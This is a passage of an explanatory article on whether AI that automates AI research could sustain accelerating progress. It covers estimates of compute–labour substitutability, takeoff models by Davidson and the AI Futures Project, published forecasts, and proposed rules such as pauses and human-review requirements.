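They estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of hiring and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably easy to substitute for each other. This comparison gave an elasticity of 2.58.

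Experiments on larger models take more compute. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments each company could run near the scale of the largest models, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between experiments and research labour at −0.10. Their theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra research labour is useless without more experiments.

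These opposite answers come from the same data. Compute became cheaper, but each large experiment became more expensive because the models grew so quickly. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. This growing share looks like a switch to a cheaper input if raw compute matters, but like paying more for an essential input if large experiments matter.

The data are too weak to support a choice between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training each year, a ratio taken from a report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant over time, but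 nobody knows whether it did.

When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the two mild complements. The evidence for easy substitution is therefore weaker than the main estimate suggests, although they say that their main findings held up in every check.

A company's need for large experiments depends partly on how much it can learn from small ones. If tests on models a thousand times smaller gave reliable answers, the same chips could test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to learn from small experiments as fixed, but better researchers could improve it by designing smaller tests or recognising which ideas don't need testing.

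When experiments are scarce, good judgement about which ideas to test becomes more valuable. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and 2% of the ideas it tests are useful, so it finds two improvements a month. Agents that generate ten times as many ideas add nothing if the company still picks 100 of them at random. Someone who picks ideas with a 4% success rate doubles the number of improvements, which has the same effect as doubling the chips for experiments.

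If people are better than AI at choosing experiments, cheap AI labour will make people more important to AI research for a while. If AI becomes better at choosing them, shortages of both human labour and computing power will limit research less. Tadepalli's conditions don't cover this possibility because they leave out experiments.

Training compute can also be a constraint. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements in algorithms paid off mainly in large training runs. If future improvements do too, a company with a fixed number of chips could discover excellent algorithms but be unable to use them. But this pattern may reflect what companies were looking for while their computing capacity grew. A company short of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

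### How far the loop falls short

Naam argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues appear to disagree, since the 15% response required is less than twice their 9% figure. But allowing for labour's share of research cost lowers the response to 3%, which leaves the loop short by a factor of about five, close to the lower end of Naam's range.

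He expects AI to improve itself without people at some point. He doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, because each improvement would still be harder to find than the last. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects AI models to become central to their own development, but he objects that the process has friction, and thinks adding more agents and compute will bring more loss and repetition. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that intelligence becomes harder to understand as science makes progress on it.

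In the models above, Lambert's friction would mean a lower λ, and Allen's brake a higher β. Tadepalli estimates the return to research from a period when most researchers were people, who presumably had more varied ideas than copies of one AI model. Lambert doesn't measure how much duplication agents add, but with an efficiency return of 1.07, it would only have to lower λ by 7% to prevent a lasting acceleration.

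The best reply to the sceptics is that the gain in research productivity per ECI point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were reporting twice the productivity gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

If research effort really doubled between those two models, the response met the 15% threshold as long as the models were no more than 4.5 ECI points apart. If only people's productivity doubled, and labour is a third of the cost, the models would have to be within 1.5 points. Anthropic could largely settle whether the threshold was met by publishing the newer model's score and measuring the gain in a trial.

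The boost to research speed from better AI won't necessarily keep rising. Each newly automated task makes better AI more useful, but as the automated tasks get faster, more of the research time is spent waiting for people and experiments. We can't tell from past averages which effect will be stronger for the next model.

Looking at a single feedback loop may also be too narrow a test of whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) analyse networks in which several technologies help to improve one another. Suppose a 1% improvement in either training software or the software that runs models speeds up further work on that software by 0.7% and work on the other by 0.4%. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone. But if both improve by 1%, progress on each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough to sustain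 one.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same approach and add a loop in which AI makes models cheaper to run and a company uses the savings to run more AI researchers. They think this loop is currently weak, because extra spending on METR's agents soon brought little further improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun.

Better models can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. This is already happening, and it could keep progress accelerating when software alone can't. This would not count as self-sustaining acceleration here, because the amount of hardware would be growing. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software ones.

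### Temporary spurts and lasting acceleration

AI progress could meet the condition for a while and then stop meeting it. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely because AI will be better at improving some parts of a model's development than others.

Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, and even infinite efficiency would cut it by only 50%, so the burst of progress ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

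A spurt may also stay confined to work with a clear score, while the economy and the parts of AI research that rely on judgement change much more slowly.

Progress also accelerates temporarily in Tadepalli's model, although he focuses on the long run. His formula gives the combined return from cheaper AI labour and newly automated tasks at each stage of automation. The next table shows this return for a developer with nine AI researchers per person, using Tadepalli's central values. As before, progress accelerates when the return is above 1.

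| Share of tasks AI can do | Combined return |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.96 |

The acceleration is strongest while people are still doing many of the tasks, because each newly automated task frees them to work on the others. Once 90% of tasks are automated, this developer can't free any more people this way, and further gains have to come from cheaper AI labour. As AI labour grows relative to the human staff, the return rises towards its long-run value of 1.07.

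According to Cunningham and colleagues, the same return at Anthropic was only about 0.6, even with the generous 9% response. Tadepalli's central values are therefore probably too optimistic about the present. His model assumes that a task is automated once it is shorter than the time horizon, that people can change jobs without losing productivity, and that they never have to wait for experiments. Any of these assumptions could explain the difference.

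Even a lasting acceleration might be hard to notice, so meeting the condition for one does not imply an explosion within a few months. With a long-run return of 1.07, doubling cumulative research raises the growth rate of technology by only about 5%, and doubling that growth rate would take about a 20,000-fold increase in cumulative research. With a return of 2, a single doubling of cumulative research would double the growth rate.

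METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast could reflect either a temporary spurt or a lasting change. Both would look the same at first, and Anthropic's staff and computing capacity were growing throughout. Better evidence of a lasting change would be a response per ECI point that stayed above the threshold for several model generations after the company had used up the easy improvements.

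Ord highlights generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Many models of an intelligence explosion predict that technology would become infinite at some finite date. Even coming close to this, without taking it literally, would require each generation to be shorter than the last. If the first generation took 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and so on, an unlimited number would fit into two years. But if people needed at least a month per generation to set goals and check results, the pace would soon level off at one generation per month.

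Progress could still be faster than exponential at that point if each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord gives examples of growth that keeps accelerating in this way without becoming infinite. But he expects such growth to end once developers can't shorten the generation time any further. Removing people might allow shorter generations, but developers would still have to wait for experiments and training runs to finish.

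## How assumptions about complementarity change forecast dates

To predict when AI will be able to do all AI research, a forecaster has to estimate how fast the research will go until then. AI that helps people do the research speeds it up and brings the date nearer. But tasks that still need people limit the speedup, and some of them may be much harder to automate than the rest, which would push the date back.

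Suppose a company would need eight years of research, at the speed of people without AI, to automate everything its researchers do. If AI doubles their speed throughout, the company needs four years. But if the last few tasks add another eight years of research to the original estimate, the company needs eight years even at the doubled speed. Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do today can therefore give very different dates if they disagree about how much research the last tasks will take.

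### Davidson's model of 2023

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to all of them. He weighted tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. He did not count a task until developers could run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing it.

Davidson's model divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute that developers need to train the more capable AI. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson's best guess was an increase of 10,000 times, but he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows as software improves, chips get cheaper and spending rises.

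In Davidson's simulation, progress from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them took about 12 years with growing human investment but no help from AI. When AI also took over tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy as it improved, the time fell to about 5 years. Across 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, the median was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median was longer for tasks in software and chip research, at 4.3 years. Those tasks may be easier to automate, so AI could reach 20% earlier there than in the economy as a whole.

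How much AI helps depends on σ, as in the task model. Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, which corresponds to a σ of two thirds, slightly above Tadepalli's 0.61. With Davidson's value, AI that did half the tasks would multiply the amount of research done each year by 2 to 8, depending on how plentiful AI labour was, and AI that did three quarters would multiply it by 4 to 64. With a σ of one half, the upper limits would be only 4 and 16.

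According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, automation contributes more than growth in human investment does only after AI does about 25% of the tasks in software and chip research. This threshold rises when the model includes bottlenecks from the remaining tasks.

Davidson also varied each input from a cautious value to an aggressive one. He ranked the seven inputs that matter most for the length of the transition, and the strength of the human bottleneck in research came sixth. The compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task came first, followed by the gap between AI that can do 20% of those tasks and AI that can do all of them. This is only weak evidence that σ matters little, because the ranking depends on how wide a range the forecaster allows for each input. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* also describes the analysis as "superficial".

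In the model, if the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a larger gap between 20% and 100% automation slows the transition but brings full automation sooner. This is because AI reaches the 20% mark earlier and so helps with more of the research. Davidson estimated that help from these earlier systems brought full automation forward by about six years.

Davidson's dates are now mainly of historical interest. The median simulation reached full automation in 2043, or in 2045 according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. Davidson assumed that software efficiency would double only every two and a half years, and he noted that a faster rate could make the date two to five years earlier. The main estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use is a threefold gain each year, which implies a doubling in less than eight months.

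### Different dates from the same starting point

A simpler calculation isolates the effect of σ. Suppose AI can do 20% of research tasks, and people without AI would need 12 years to automate the rest, with each percentage point taking equally long. Suppose also that AI labour is so plentiful that research capacity is always at its ceiling, and that progress rises with the square root of capacity. The number of years until full automation is then

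$$15\int_{0.2}^{1}(1-\alpha)^{\frac{1}{2(1-\sigma)}}\,d\alpha$$

The 15 is the number of years people alone would take to automate all the tasks at this pace. The table gives the result for four values of σ. It also shows when research becomes three times as fast as it would be without AI, and what happens if each percentage point in the last tenth of the tasks takes ten times as much research to automate as the others.

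| σ | Years until research is three times as fast | Years until full automation | Years until full automation if the last tenth is ten times as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 1/2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 2/3 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 5/6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If AI reached the 20% mark at the start of 2027, full automation would come in 2028 on the bottom row and in 2034 on the top row. The two dates differ only because of the assumption about how much the tasks humans still do hold back the rest.

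Making the last tenth of tasks difficult adds almost three years to the forecast when σ is 0 and almost nothing when σ is 5/6. At the higher value, research is going so fast by the time it reaches those tasks that even hard problems are solved quickly. A forecaster who argues for a much later date because the last tasks are difficult therefore also has to assume strong complementarity.

If AI could never do 2% of the tasks, full automation would have no date. The years in the column for a threefold speed-up would stay the same, because that speed-up never requires AI to do more than 89% of the tasks.

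The lower rows are too optimistic for a developer with little AI labour. With nine AI researchers per person, capacity never exceeds ten times that of the human staff, so full automation would take at least 3.8 years whatever the value of σ. But AI labour could become much more plentiful. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. The table also leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, both of which would lengthen the times in every row.

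### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the models behind *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario. Its milestones include the Automated Coder (AI that fully automates coding) and superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks).

The model treats research judgement separately from coding, so people may still have to choose the experiments after the first milestone. The length of this delay depends on how much automated coding speeds up the rest of the research. Suppose AI takes over all the coding in 2029, and automating research judgement would take another two years at the old speed of research. If automated coding triples that speed, the two years shrink to eight months. If a shortage of chips for experiments limits the gain to 20%, they shrink only to 20 months.

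The new model forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. AI Futures Project attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point. For example, if full automation of coding needs six years of research by people working without AI, it would take three years with an average speed-up of 2, but almost five with an average speed-up of 1.25.

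Forecasts of this type therefore depend on accurate estimates of current uplift. A forecaster who relied on overestimates like those developers made in METR's 2025 trial would predict full automation too early, even if the rest of the model were perfect.

The model has many other inputs. Its authors have published a basic sensitivity analysis and say that some inputs matter far more than others. The main controls on the model's website set the five inputs with the largest effect on the results.

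The group has continued to revise its forecasts, and in January 2026 it clarified how they had changed since *AI 2027*. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of AI's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons will reach an earlier date with a shorter doubling time, even if the way people and AI work together has not changed.

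### What the published forecasts predict

Some public forecasts about automated AI research predict how much AI will help people, others predict what AI will do alone, and others predict how fast progress will become. These forecasts often appear side by side as if they were about one event.

| Forecast | Date or probability | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | AI alone |
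| Jack Clark, AI builds its successor without people | About 60% by the end of 2028 | AI alone |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI completes months-long research projects | Mid-2028, if recent trends continue | AI alone |
| METR's pilot, progress becomes three times as fast | 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) by 2029 | Acceleration |
| Davidson, AI can do all cognitive tasks | 2043 (median simulation) | AI alone |

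OpenAI's 2028 date is a target, which a company may set partly to motivate staff and investors. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. That milestone involves people working with AI's help. Meeting the 2028 target would not by itself show that OpenAI's models were improving faster.

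Clark made his forecast in May 2026 and also gave a chance of about 30% by 2027. The forecast is for an AI system to build a successor with no human involvement, so a single task that still needed a person would delay that event. The forecast doesn't specify how long the AI would take to build the successor.

The mid-2028 date comes from extending the trend in METR's time horizons, which Chan, Winter and colleagues describe as doubling about every three months since 2024. Getting from 16-hour tasks to projects of about three months' full-time work takes five doublings. These would take 15 months at the three-month rate, 20 to 23 months at the AI Futures Project's rate, and almost three years at the seven-month rate of earlier years.

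This extrapolation has no term for human help or human bottlenecks, and it relies on benchmark tasks, which may be a poor guide to real research. Chan, Winter and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative, but write that full automation within the next few years "should be taken seriously".

In METR's 2025 pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predictions, gave 8%. People working with AI could bring about such an acceleration even if AI never worked alone.

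These figures are hard to reconcile with Clark's. In every row of the table for different values of σ, research becomes three times as fast before AI can do all of it. Someone who accepted that result and shared Clark's 60% would have to give a threefold acceleration a probability of at least 60%. The pilot's participants answered before METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which may explain part of the difference. Chip shortages could explain some of the rest, since AI might build its successor alone but take about as long as people do.

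Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 expected AI to get better at coding first, then become more autonomous, and eventually make discoveries. In the first two stages, AI helps people, who still oversee the work or set its direction. It completes whole research cycles alone only in the last stage.

Participants disagreed about the step from helping people to replacing them. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new concepts could overcome. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. One company researcher said that once models could evaluate their own answers, human time would "drop out" as a constraint.

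This disagreement about the last human tasks also produced the different dates in the calculation above. Someone who thinks AI will learn to judge ideas as a by-product of better coding has little reason to expect a long final stage. But someone who thinks judgement needs a conceptual breakthrough could accept every current measurement of how much AI helps and still put full automation decades away.

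The interviews are less useful for estimating how many researchers hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues recruited some of them because they had published on recursive self-improvement. Researchers who think the subject is not worth discussing were probably less likely to accept.

### Rules that keep people involved

Most of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, but companies and governments can keep people in the process for longer than the technology requires. Davidson's estimates allow for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months because of catastrophic risks.

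The effect of such a rule depends on its form. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate how fast progress could become after full automation if nothing else held it back. In their calculation, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The next table applies several hypothetical rules to their nine doublings.

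| Rule | Months for nine doublings | Length of the ninth doubling (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0.5 |
| One six-month pause | 23 | 0.5 |
| One month of human review for each doubling | 26 | 1.5 |
| At most one doubling every three months | 29 | 3 |

A single pause delays all later progress by six months without changing its pace. Human review at first adds less than a quarter to the time a doubling takes, but by the ninth doubling it triples that time. A speed limit has no effect until the third doubling, and then it prevents any further acceleration.

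The figures for the case without a rule are very uncertain. Chan, Winter and colleagues base them on average returns to research in three areas of AI, and the uncertainty range for two of those areas includes values at which progress would slow down. If progress did slow down, a speed limit might never take effect, but compulsory reviews would still take time.

They propose several measures that could take these forms. Governments could make continued development or deployment depend on wider consultation or on adequate safety measures, such as reliable monitoring of automated research. They could limit how much capabilities increase within a given period. They could work with AI companies and data centre operators on ways to pause particular research workloads. Ord mentions similar options, including monthly speed limits, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability and a requirement to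 keep meaningful human control.

The proposals have some support inside the industry, since the paper's contributors include Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But a company that waits for human review could fall behind one that doesn't. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways of verifying any agreement to slow down. They also warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing research at every company except one it favoured.

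The interviewed researchers were divided over "red lines", meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One feared that limits would hold back useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. Another pointed out that the more precisely a government defines a limit, the less closely the limit matches the danger. Almost all the researchers favoured greater transparency.

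Chan, Winter and colleagues propose that companies report to governments and outside auditors on how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and on how much hard-to-automate tasks limit their progress. They see indirect evidence that such tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances quickly enough. But they found no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will limit research, so forecasters have to guess.
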